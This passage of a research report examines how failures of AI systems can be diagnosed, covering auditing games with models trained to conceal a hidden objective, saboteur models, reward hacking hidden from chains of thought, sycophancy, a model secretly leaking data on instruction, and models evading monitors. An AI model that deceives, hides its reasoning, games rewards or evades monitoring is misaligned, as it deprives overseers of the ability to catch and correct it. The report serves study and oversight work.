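Low accuracy on these benchmarks may mean that a system is hard to investigate, that the judge is poor or that the labels are debatable. TraceElephant allows a rough comparison of the first two explanations. With complete traces and the same judging method, step accuracy was 30.6%, 30.8% and 29.6% for its three systems, although one was a single coding agent and the other two were teams. Changing the method had a far larger effect, with average step accuracy rising from 12.9% when the judge searched by repeatedly halving the trace to 30.3% when it could move freely through the trace and look things up. A regulator who compared two products using different judges could easily mistake a better judge for a more investigable product.

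How much harder one system seems to diagnose than another also depends on the method. A judge that read step by step found the error in 22.4% of runs by one of the teams but only 6.8% of the coding agent's runs, so an assessor who used only that method would have concluded that the coding agent was much harder to diagnose.

The difficulty of the diagnostic question also matters. *Verifying the Verifiers* classifies failures on a programming benchmark using a taxonomy that separates the agent's errors from defects in the task. Human annotators reached a kappa of 0.929. GPT-5.2 Codex, which could run code and tests in a sandbox, agreed with people almost as well, at 0.833. Sandbox access helped some models more than others, and weaker models too often attributed the agent's failures to the task. An investigability score would therefore have to specify how precise the diagnosis must be.

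A tester could measure the system's own contribution by planting the same faults in two designs and giving both sets of traces to the same investigators. Neither Guo nor Shah and colleagues did this. Guo changed the scores that people saw but not the system, and Shah and colleagues had no version of Hyperscribe without stages for comparison.

All of these benchmarks also assume that the failure began at some step of the run. If the planner's misreading came from its training, step 1 could still be the benchmark's correct answer, but it would not explain the failure. To test whether investigators can find causes of that kind, researchers train a hidden objective into a model.

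## Audits of models with a planted hidden objective

Researchers borrow fault insertion from electronics to test whether investigators can find a cause that lies in training. One group trains a model to pursue and conceal an objective, and a second group, which doesn't know the objective, tries to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known exercise of this kind, an "auditing game" published in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

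### A model trained to exploit its grader

Developers usually train a model partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader is often a reward model, a second neural network that estimates how good an answer is. Reward models have biases that the model being trained can learn to exploit. For example, *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) found that a leading open-weight reward model often favored answers with redundant spacing or invented content.

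For the game, Marks and colleagues used a list of 52 supposed biases. According to the list, reward models like chocolate in recipes, film recommendations, and a country's population in parentheses after its name. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe three stages of training:

1. The model learned about the biases from synthetic documents, which presented them as the findings of an Oxford study.
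2. Example answers and reinforcement learning taught it to exploit the biases and to hide that it was doing so.
3. Adversarial training taught it to resist questions designed to make it confess.

The researchers left five biases out of the second stage, so the model's only training on them came from the documents. In the replication with the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, the model still exploited these biases. This suggests that it had learned a general objective, to do whatever reward models score highly, as well as a set of habits.

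An auditor who talks to a model with a planted hidden objective sees oddities that seem unrelated, such as chocolate in a recipe where it doesn't belong or a film recommendation after an explanation of photosynthesis. The correct diagnosis is the single objective that explains all of them, not a list of the oddities.

### Four teams with unequal access

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only query the model, much as a customer could, and did not find the objective.

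This is direct evidence that access affects investigability, since all the teams investigated the same model with the same planted cause. But only one team had restricted access, so its failure may partly reflect who was on it. The successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show how much each kind of access contributed.

Searching the training data is the simplest of the methods that mattered. Semantic search finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording. An auditor who notices the model adding chocolate to recipes can search for text about both, and may find a document that explains why reward models supposedly like chocolate. The search is unusually effective here because the designers put a plain-English explanation of the cause in the data.

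The model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing each token, and each activation mixes many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks an activation into a small number of "features" from a large catalog. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. In the replication, one feature was active when the model quoted a population, added needless decimals, recommended a film or urged users to vote. It was also active on the synthetic documents about the biases, which connected these behaviors to their source in training. However, the feature also responds to chemistry terms, and the researchers already knew the hidden objective when they found it. They are unsure whether it would have helped a team that did not know.

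A third method needs neither weights nor data. The model had learned to conceal its objective when it wrote as an assistant, so an auditor can have it write something else, such as the user's next message or a third-person text about the assistant's strange behavior. In the original model, 11.4% of the third-person texts revealed something about the biases. At that rate, 25 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one revealing text. The method almost never worked on the replication after its adversarial training, so an auditor's success with only query access may depend on how thoroughly the model learned to conceal its objective. Many hosted chat services also don't give customers the control over raw text that this method requires.

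### Automated auditors

People can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh any number of times, so their success rate can be measured. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick with an early hypothesis. When another agent ran many of these investigations in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42% for the same model.

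Anthropic found that semantic search and interpretability tools were key to winning the game. It had used this game while developing the agent, so the rates may be higher than they would be on an unfamiliar model.

Interpretability tools matter more when nobody can search the training data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The first model earned more reward when the reconstruction was more accurate. Without the training data, agents using this tool found the hidden objective in roughly 12 to 15% of attempts, four to five times as often as agents using other methods. A keyword search of the training data finds the same objective within seconds.

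The descriptions often contain false details. A text about Korean history may yield a description that names a book the text never mentions, although the general theme is usually right. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims and improved results on several auditing tasks. They also found that training for too long worsened performance on some of these tasks.

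### AuditBench and the gap between a tool and its user

Results from one planted objective may not hold for others, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviors. The behaviors include flattery, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and skepticism about AI regulation. For each behavior, two models learned it from documents that described it and two from conversations in which an assistant behaved that way. Within each pair, one model had weaker training against confessing and the other had stronger training. Before this training, the models often confessed when asked directly. Afterwards they confessed far less often, especially if they had the stronger training.

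The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It made 16 attempts on each audited model with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses per attempt. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right, which in electronics would correspond to an ambiguity group of up to ten.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent writes system prompts and messages | 35.5% |
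| Honesty steering | Alters the activations to push the model toward honest answers | 22.3% |
| Petri summaries | Summarizes 50 test conversations that another agent held with the model | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, without a helper | The agent puts words in the model's mouth, has it write the user's turn or has it continue a plain text | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Prefilling with a helper | A second model writes many varied openings for the answer | 51.6% |
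| User sampling with a helper | A second model sets up many conversations for the user's turn | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a helper | A second model writes many texts to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools don't require access to the model's internals, but the auditor needs more control over the model's input than a chat window gives. Tools that read or change activations helped only with the easiest targets. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had the same weaker training but had learned from demonstrations. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

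Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool may produce good evidence when researchers test it alone but still not help an agent that has it, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. Agents often did not use the tools they had. In two-thirds of the attempts that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. Some tools also distracted the agent. For example, honesty steering made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time on false leads.

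The agent did not always reach the right hypothesis, even with good evidence. One model wrote code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder revealed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which were directly relevant to that behavior, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles. The same tool helped with the model that opposed AI regulation, raising the agent's successes from one to eight of 16 attempts. Text completion with a helper raised them to 15.

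To succeed on AuditBench, an agent must identify what a model does, but not what in its training caused the behavior. An agent that reports "this model flatters its users" succeeds even if it never looks for the documents or conversations that trained the model to flatter. These rates therefore measure something closer to detection than to diagnosis, which would also require finding the source of the behavior.

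An agent can also find the evidence but lose it while writing its report. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested Anthropic's own audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit, and a researcher had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly. The automated auditor's own report and average scores revealed only one saboteur. Its summaries of single transcripts almost always noted the sabotage by the other two, but the agent lost that evidence among thousands of milder problems when it combined the summaries. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide, so in that respect the test was easier than the 2025 game.

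### How the planting method changes the score

Researchers also have to decide how to plant a cause. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much that choice matters. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the methods so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

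The models still differed widely in how easily four interpretability tools revealed the quirk, and no method of planting the quirk consistently made it easiest to detect. One method mixed the quirk into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise. These quirks were often harder to find than those planted the usual way, with brief extra training on the quirk alone. Quirks were even harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers.

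Planting a quirk can also damage a model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, reexamined models from two earlier projects. In one project, the modified models scored 85.7% as high as the original on a test of chat quality, and their written reasoning had become easy to distinguish from the original's. This damage may make interpretability tools look worse than they are. Across 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' project, the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into likely words, revealed the quirk better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge.

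These two effects work in opposite directions, so nobody can correct an audit score for artificial planting by simply subtracting a few points.

### Natural failures with full access

When GPT-4o began flattering its users in April 2025, OpenAI had everything the successful teams had, plus the reward signals and the previous version of the model. It finished releasing the update on April 25, saw by April 27 that something was wrong, and began a full rollback on April 28. OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on May 2.

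OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also suspected that the model's memory of past conversations made flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

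A week is a short time, and OpenAI deserves credit for its tentative wording. But more time alone would not have shown which changes mattered. OpenAI would have had to retrain the model with some of them left out. Three changes make eight combinations, and OpenAI mentions more than three. The postmortem reports no such experiment. The rollback removed the flattery without needing one, and this also removed much of the pressure to find the cause.

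OpenAI got further with a stranger problem, which it describes in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often than before, mostly in odd metaphors. The increase continued with later models, and the company traced it in several steps:

1. Analysts looked at where the word occurred. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, which accounted for 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The rate per answer was therefore about 78 times as high as elsewhere.
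2. They compared training answers to the same task with and without creature words. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets.
3. They tracked the word through training and found that it also became more common in answers without the Nerdy prompt, at nearly the same relative pace.
4. They searched the example answers used to train GPT-5.5 and found many goblins there. Some training examples come from earlier models' output, so the habit could pass from one stage of training to the next.

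The second step gives strong evidence that the reward favored goblins. The account of how the goblins spread rests mainly on correlations, because OpenAI does not report training a matching model without that reward. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and showed the same behavior.

This case was easier to diagnose than GPT-4o's flattery because analysts could count a word instead of having to judge what was flattering, and because mentions of goblins were concentrated in one personality with its own reward. Even so, OpenAI found the cause only about four months after its first check. It mentions no tools that read the model's internals. Its staff counted words, compared rewards and searched data, all of which an outside investigator could do if the company shared the records.

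An interpretability tool did help Anthropic diagnose a failure that nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to describe the model's activations, and the descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. The researchers suspected that in some training examples the question had been translated into English but the answer had not, and they searched the training data and found such examples.

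The tool may not have been necessary. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the behavior, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five hypotheses. Claude Opus 4.1 put the right one first in nine of ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 in three of ten. Karvonen and colleagues already knew the cause when they wrote the description, which may have made the cause easier to guess. Either way, the search of the training data confirmed the hypothesis.

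### Whether planted causes predict natural ones

The main argument for planting causes is that the correct diagnosis is then known, which is seldom true of natural failures. Planted causes can also closely resemble natural ones. The goblins arose because a reward favored an irrelevant feature of the answers, much as the supposed reward models in the auditing game favored chocolate. Researchers report that methods from the game informed Anthropic's later audits of real models.

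Karvonen and colleagues provide the best opposing evidence. They collected unexpected behaviors that nobody had planted and tested possible explanations by editing the prompt. In 26 of 30 answers, for example, the open-weight model Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers a piece of code could return. When the researchers renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in one of 30 answers. Finding and testing an explanation this way cost less than $2 in model fees.

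They then asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change the behavior. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations). None of the three tools improved the predictions for either model studied. This held for agents built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

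Karvonen and colleagues' proposed explanation is that a planted quirk shows up as something foreign. If a model has a secret word, for example, an auditor can look for a concept that is active although nothing in the conversation mentions it. But the cause of a natural behavior is often an ordinary part of the prompt, such as the parameter name "max", and the tools seldom show that it drives the behavior. For edits that changed a behavior, the causal link appeared in the natural language autoencoder's output only 0.6% of the time.

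This result covers only causes in the prompt, not in training. The agents could also read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment itself. A tool that can't explain why "max" misled Gemma might still help find a faulty batch of training data, as it may have done for Claude Opus 4.6.

Planted causes are also harder to find in one respect, because their designers often train the model to conceal them. GPT-4o flattered people openly, and ChatGPT's users could see the goblins. A natural objective that a model actively hid could be harder to find than anything in AuditBench, but nobody has a confirmed example to test this on.

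On this evidence, a success rate on planted causes doesn't predict the rate on natural ones, and a tool that performs best in one setting may add nothing in the other. Training records are more consistently useful across both settings. Searching the training data helped in the auditing game, the goblin investigation and the language-switching case, where investigators could look for one main source each time. GPT-4o's flattery probably had several sources, and searching the data would not have shown how they combined. Planting two or three interacting causes in a model's original training would test investigators on that kind of failure, but the audits described here each planted a single objective or behavior.

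## Chain-of-thought monitorability as a deployment criterion

Searching the training data may explain a model's habit, but it seldom explains a single decision in one run. To explain a single decision, investigators usually start with the chain of thought, which reveals more in some models than in others. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is the closest existing proposal to a deployment gate based on investigability. It recommends that developers measure how much can be learned from their models' chains of thought, publish the results and weigh them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

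The paper has about 40 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They mainly wanted to catch misbehavior early with a monitor, an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious. They set no minimum score. Under their proposals, a developer might return to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability fell during training, or accept a small fall in exchange for a large improvement in the model's behavior. A developer that chose an architecture without readable reasoning would explain why in the system card, the safety report released with a new model.

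### Why hard tasks leave readable reasoning

Nearly all leading models are transformers, which produce each token by passing data through a fixed stack of layers. Results move only from earlier layers to later ones, so a model can use a later layer's result in an earlier layer only by writing it down as a token and reading it back. If a model has 100 layers and each performs one step, a calculation of 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, needs at least ten passes through the stack. Only the written text can carry results from the end of one pass to the start of the next.

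Korbak and colleagues conclude that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can normally read this text because models learn from human language. On easier tasks a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning, but it often does. One model they cite wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A sentence like that would settle the projector case, but an investigator can't count on finding one when the model could have acted without writing it.

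The argument depends on three conditions. First, the harmful behavior must require long reasoning, which Korbak and colleagues consider likely for sabotage or for a model copying itself to another computer, but not for every dangerous action. Second, the incriminating part of the reasoning must appear in the text, since a model could write down harmless steps and do the rest in its activations. Third, the text must remain readable, and reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does not reward clear English.

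Developers can also make the chain of thought less reliable by grading it, even indirectly. If people see the reasoning when they rate answers, their ratings may teach the model to write reasoning that looks good. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues made no recommendation on whether to show users the chain of thought. Visible reasoning would help the office manager investigate her projector, but would also give the company a reason to train the model to avoid embarrassing thoughts.

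### Faithful text and useful text

Researchers usually call the trace fidelity of reasoning text its faithfulness. They test it by changing the input and observing the result, because nobody can read a model's true reasons directly and compare them with what it wrote. In a typical experiment, they add a hint to a question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint.

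Korbak and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 experiments of this kind, by Yanda Chen and colleagues, as evidence that reasoning text is an incomplete record. They also point out that most faithfulness tests use simple questions that a model can answer without writing anything, so these tests can't show whether the model would also leave out something it needed to write down.

OpenAI measures monitorability instead of full faithfulness. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) define monitorability as whether a monitor can predict a property of interest about an agent's behavior from its reasoning. They consider full faithfulness too strict a requirement and perhaps impossible to measure. For example, a model doing long multiplication may not write out that 2 × 2 = 4. Its text is then not completely faithful, but any reader who knows this fact can still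 follow the calculation.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three ways monitoring fails. The text may omit the information, contain it in a form that nobody understands, or state it clearly to a monitor that still draws the wrong conclusion. Omission is the worst for an investigator, because a better reader or more time can help with the other two. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes easy-to-run measures of whether the text is legible and covers the reasoning.

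Training can teach a model to leave misbehavior out of its chain of thought. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that penalizing bad thoughts may hide them while the bad behavior continues. Google has since published figures in the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), from a small training run outside its production models in which the training process had access to the model's thoughts. Signs of reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating on the task) rose by 26% during training, while words related to hacking fell by 61%. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. A chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it is therefore weaker evidence of honest work if the training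 process had access to the model's thoughts.

### Three kinds of test and one metric

OpenAI's evaluation suite, which Guan and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives a model a task and then asks a second model, the monitor, a question about what the first one did. Researchers know the right answer and can vary whether the monitor sees the chain of thought, the actions or both. The suite has three kinds of test:

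| Kind of test | What the monitor has to determine | Equivalent question about the projector |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a change that the researchers made, such as adding a hint, influenced the answer | Did hidden text on the shop's page cause the order? |
| Process | Which steps the model took on a task with few valid routes, such as a math problem that only certain theorems can solve | Did the assistant check the manager's request before paying? |
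| Outcome property | Whether the output has a property that the researchers can measure, such as cheating on a coding task | Did the assistant buy something without permission? |

The metric is called g-mean², the square of a geometric mean. It combines the true positive rate (the share of runs with the property that the monitor flags) and the true negative rate (the share of runs without it that the monitor clears):

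g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating runs and clears 90% of the honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flips a coin scores about 0.25, and one that flags every run scores zero. On the Aegis benchmark, by contrast, indiscriminate blame earned almost half of the maximum score.

Intervention tests need a correction, because the model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Let p₀ be how often the model gives that answer without the hint, and p₁ how often it does so with the hint. If p₀ is 20% and p₁ is 80%, the hint accounts for (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁, or 75%, of the hinted answers. The hint did not influence the other 25%, so the monitor has no influence to detect in them, and OpenAI accounts for this share when it calculates the score.

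Guan and colleagues at OpenAI sample each question 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. Even if the change has no effect, chance will make it look effective for about half the questions. They now use 60% of the samples to decide whether an effect is real and the rest to calculate the score. Splitting the samples this way removed an apparent fall in monitorability during one training run. The test measured whether a monitor could spot sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance, but by late in training the model had almost stopped sandbagging, so the monitor was being scored on ordinary mistakes.

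OpenAI doesn't report an intervention result if fewer than 10% of the questions show a detectable effect, or an outcome result if there are fewer than three positive cases. A well-behaved model may therefore have no score on some tests, and a deployment gate would need a rule for missing scores. Three positive cases would also be far too few to justify keeping a product off the market.

### The results for GPT-6 Astra

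OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), monitors that read only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra at most reasoning lengths, and monitors that also saw the actions generally did worse too. Most of the gap arises because Astra writes less, with a chain of thought that is often short and sometimes empty. Earlier work had found that monitorability tends to improve with longer reasoning, and on most tests the difference between the two models largely disappears when both reason at length.

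Wording explains some of the rest. When a coding task was impossible to complete honestly, Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as normal code modularization. OpenAI does not regard this as proof of deliberate concealment, but an investigator who read only Astra's reasoning could mistake cheating for a design decision.

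Monitors that saw only the models' actions scored higher with Astra than with Sol, but a higher score did not always mean a more transparent model. In one test, OpenAI instructed both models to leak confidential figures secretly. Astra was no less intent on hiding the leak than Sol, but it did so less skillfully, so the monitor caught it more often. Anyone using the score as a deployment criterion would need to look at the individual tests before treating a higher score as an improvement.

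Astra also has more control over what it writes while reasoning. OpenAI tests this by attaching an instruction about the reasoning to an ordinary question, for example to avoid certain words. Asked to think about something else while it answered a history question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the correct answer. Low control is desirable here, because it suggests that a model can't easily shape its reasoning for whoever reads it. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had presented low control as a reason for confidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests before Astra's release, and the system card includes them:

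| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: instructions about the reasoning that the model followed, for texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| AISI: the same kind of instruction | 48% | 93% |
| AISI: difficulty of math problems that the model solves half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The two rows on control differ because the testers used different samples, and longer reasoning is harder to control. Both show a large increase. Astra and other recent models are also better than earlier ones at evading monitors when testers tell them to.

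A test covers only the properties somebody thought to measure. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control over its chain of thought, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for measuring such control did not yet exist. A deployment gate based on the tests of that time would have missed this control.

### Reasoning without text

The last row of the table is directly relevant to Korbak and colleagues' argument. Its minutes measure how long a strong student would take to solve a problem, not how long the model takes. By December AISI's estimate for Astra had risen to about 40 minutes, compared with at most about six for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's results. AISI had warned in September that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure.

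The more reasoning a model can do in its activations, the fewer tasks require it to write that reasoning down. Better training on ordinary text is one way models gain this ability. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better, reason better without a chain of thought. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over the reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models grow more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) wants every leading developer to publish how perplexity relates to reasoning without a chain of thought, as OpenAI has done.

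Architecture may be another cause. A looped transformer sends data through the same layers several times before writing a token. In the example above, ten loops through 100 layers would complete all 1,000 steps without writing anything down. Researchers call reasoning in a model's internal numbers "neuralese". *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) recounts a report in The Information that Astra has a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, an outside investigator of the Hugging Face intrusion, said that if the report is true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. draganover describes the reported design as a looped transformer.

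OpenAI's public statements only partly address the report. The company is quite confident that architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. That does not settle how much architecture contributed to Astra's ability to reason without a chain of thought, and Pachocki and colleagues found that some architectural changes do improve this ability. It is also unclear how far a result on math problems applies to agents. Over a long task, an agent can keep intermediate results in files and tool calls, where an investigator can find them.

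### Catching an action and explaining it

A monitor watching an agent at work and an investigator examining a failure afterward may read the same text for different purposes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) includes both tasks in oversight, but defines an agent as monitorable to the extent that somebody can catch it doing something undesirable. The definition doesn't require that anyone can explain why the agent did it.

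A monitor catches an action by checking for something chosen in advance, such as the agent spending money without permission. One suspicious phrase may be enough. If the projector assistant wrote "I'll place the order now", a monitor could stop the payment. But the same phrase would fit an injected instruction, a misread request or an edited system prompt, so an investigator could not tell from it which to fix. False alarms also matter less in monitoring when they take little effort to check, whereas an investigator has to settle on one cause or a specific combination of causes.

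Claude Mythos 5's upload of a malicious package to PyPI illustrates the difference. A monitor reading the transcript could have seen what the model was doing and predicted the upload. But the transcript was poor evidence of why the model did it, and relying on it led Anthropic to a mistaken first diagnosis.

OpenAI's intervention tests come closest to an investigator's question, because they are used to check whether a particular influence changed the answer. Astra did badly on one of them, a set of health questions called "Patient Opinion". The researchers' change shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of the change, even when Astra reasoned at length. However, Astra acknowledged the influence in its final answers more often than Sol did, so an investigator should not assume that the chain of thought is always more candid than the final answer.

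Even a perfect score on such a test would not amount to a diagnosis, because the monitor has to answer a question about one known change, whereas an investigator must first think of the possible causes. Averaging the intervention tests with the others also hides the result that matters most to an investigator. A model could score well overall because monitors easily see when it cheats, even if its text rarely shows what influenced it.

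Conversely, text that is nearly useless to a monitor may still help an investigator. A monitor may have seconds to decide, while an investigator can spend weeks on a difficult passage, ask the developer what an abbreviation means and rerun the model with one thing changed. AISI found that Astra writes in a compressed style with some phrases of unclear meaning, but expected context to explain some of them. The text must have been kept and left unaltered, however, and agents altered some entries in OpenAI's transcripts.

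Outside investigators may not get the raw reasoning text. OpenAI gives customers summaries of it, and up to 80% of these summaries were missing when AISI tested long simulated cyberattacks. The published score measures what a monitor can learn from the raw text, so it overstates what the office manager or her lawyer could learn.

### Evidence that need not be complete

Reasoning text can be useful evidence even when it leaves things out. As Korbak and colleagues argue, if a task is too hard for a model to do without writing, some of the reasoning it used must be in the text.

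OpenAI has tested this on Astra. Researchers chose math problems that take the model between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to solve them secretly while doing an unrelated programming job. A monitor that could see the model's reasoning and actions detected the hidden calculation every time. The monitor was told to look for irrelevant math, which made its job easier than an investigator's. The result still supports the claim that necessary reasoning leaves evidence, even in a model with strong control over its text.

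The reply covers some failures better than others. Planning an attack on another company over several days probably requires a good deal of writing, and METR could reconstruct much of what OpenAI's agents were trying to do. Buying a projector requires very little writing. If Astra can solve, without writing anything, a math problem that takes a good student half an hour, it can surely misread a request for a shortlist the same way. Many of the everyday failures that a company or court has to explain are this simple. For these, investigators should treat the chain of thought as testimony and check it against other evidence, such as a replay without the suspected cause.

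### Whether a score binds a developer

OpenAI does not treat its monitorability score as a binding condition of release. It released Astra on the day it reported the decline. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) defends the release mainly by arguing that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools.

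This resembles the weighing that Korbak and colleagues proposed. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was one of their co-authors. But the two considerations are not independent, because if the flags came from monitors that read Astra's reasoning, some of the fall could reflect misbehavior that those monitors missed. OpenAI acknowledges that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should take the limits of monitoring into account.

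OpenAI has promised something closer to a gate for the future. It will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behavior carries over to unfamiliar situations. It doesn't quantify the limit or name a test or outside body for determining when a model has crossed it. Pachocki and colleagues call monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, so a bad enough result could in principle undermine the case for a model. OpenAI already uses evaluations that can block a model's internal use, but it describes these as tests of alignment.

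It is less clear how much weight Anthropic and Google DeepMind give such scores when they decide on a release. According to draganover, Anthropic and OpenAI are discussing how to move beyond monitoring the chain of thought. If they replace it with tools that read activations, a rule that covers only reasoning text would soon be testing a method they no longer use.

A binding score would also give developers a reason to train models to raise it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that this can work, with gains in both monitorability and faithfulness, but it is not yet known how well the gains survive further training or a model's attempts at evasion. Training that affects the text more crudely can go wrong, as Google's small run shows. Models themselves may be less able to inflate the score. Astra's score did not rise when OpenAI told it to be more monitorable on the impossible coding tasks,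 but it fell when OpenAI told it to be less monitorable.

*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that progress in capabilities must not reduce scrutiny. Testing whether a monitor would have caught the projector purchase is useful for accountability but insufficient. A court or regulator would also want to know how often investigators who read Astra's reasoning reach the right explanation, and OpenAI's published scores do not measure that.

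## How investigability could be scored and standardized

Measuring how often investigators reach the right explanation takes seeded failures, a fixed body of evidence and a rule for marking the answers. Existing methods supply parts of this. Some check only that records exist, some grade how much a system provides, and a few count correct diagnoses:

| Method | What it measures | Who tests | What it misses |
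|---|---|---|---|
| Flight recorder rules | Presence of records, up to 88 parameters kept for 25 hours | The airline and its regulator | Whether the parameters would reveal the cause |
| Fault isolation demonstrations | Correct diagnosis, as the share of detected faults traced to one unit or a few | The manufacturer, often with the buyer watching | Faults that nobody inserted |
| IEEE 7001 | Level of provision, from 0 to 5 | An assessor | Whether the log works and the recorded reasons are true |
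| Article 12 of the EU AI Act | Presence of records | Usually the provider itself | Whether anyone can diagnose a failure from the log |
| METR's check of OpenAI's transcripts | Presence of records, a bit over 90% of the activity on one message board | Researchers whom OpenAI invited | How often the resulting diagnoses were right |
| Repeat runs of financial cases | Reproducibility, with changed verdicts in 3 of 32 cases after later releases | A researcher with a customer's access | Why a verdict changed |
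| Failure attribution benchmarks | Correct diagnosis, about half of the decisive steps in short runs | Researchers, with AI judges | Causes outside the run, such as training |
| Audits for hidden objectives | Correct diagnosis, by three of four teams in the best-known game | Mostly the developer's own researchers | Natural causes and combinations of causes |
| Monitorability scores | Whether a monitor can detect a chosen property | Mostly the developer | Causes that nobody thought to ask about |

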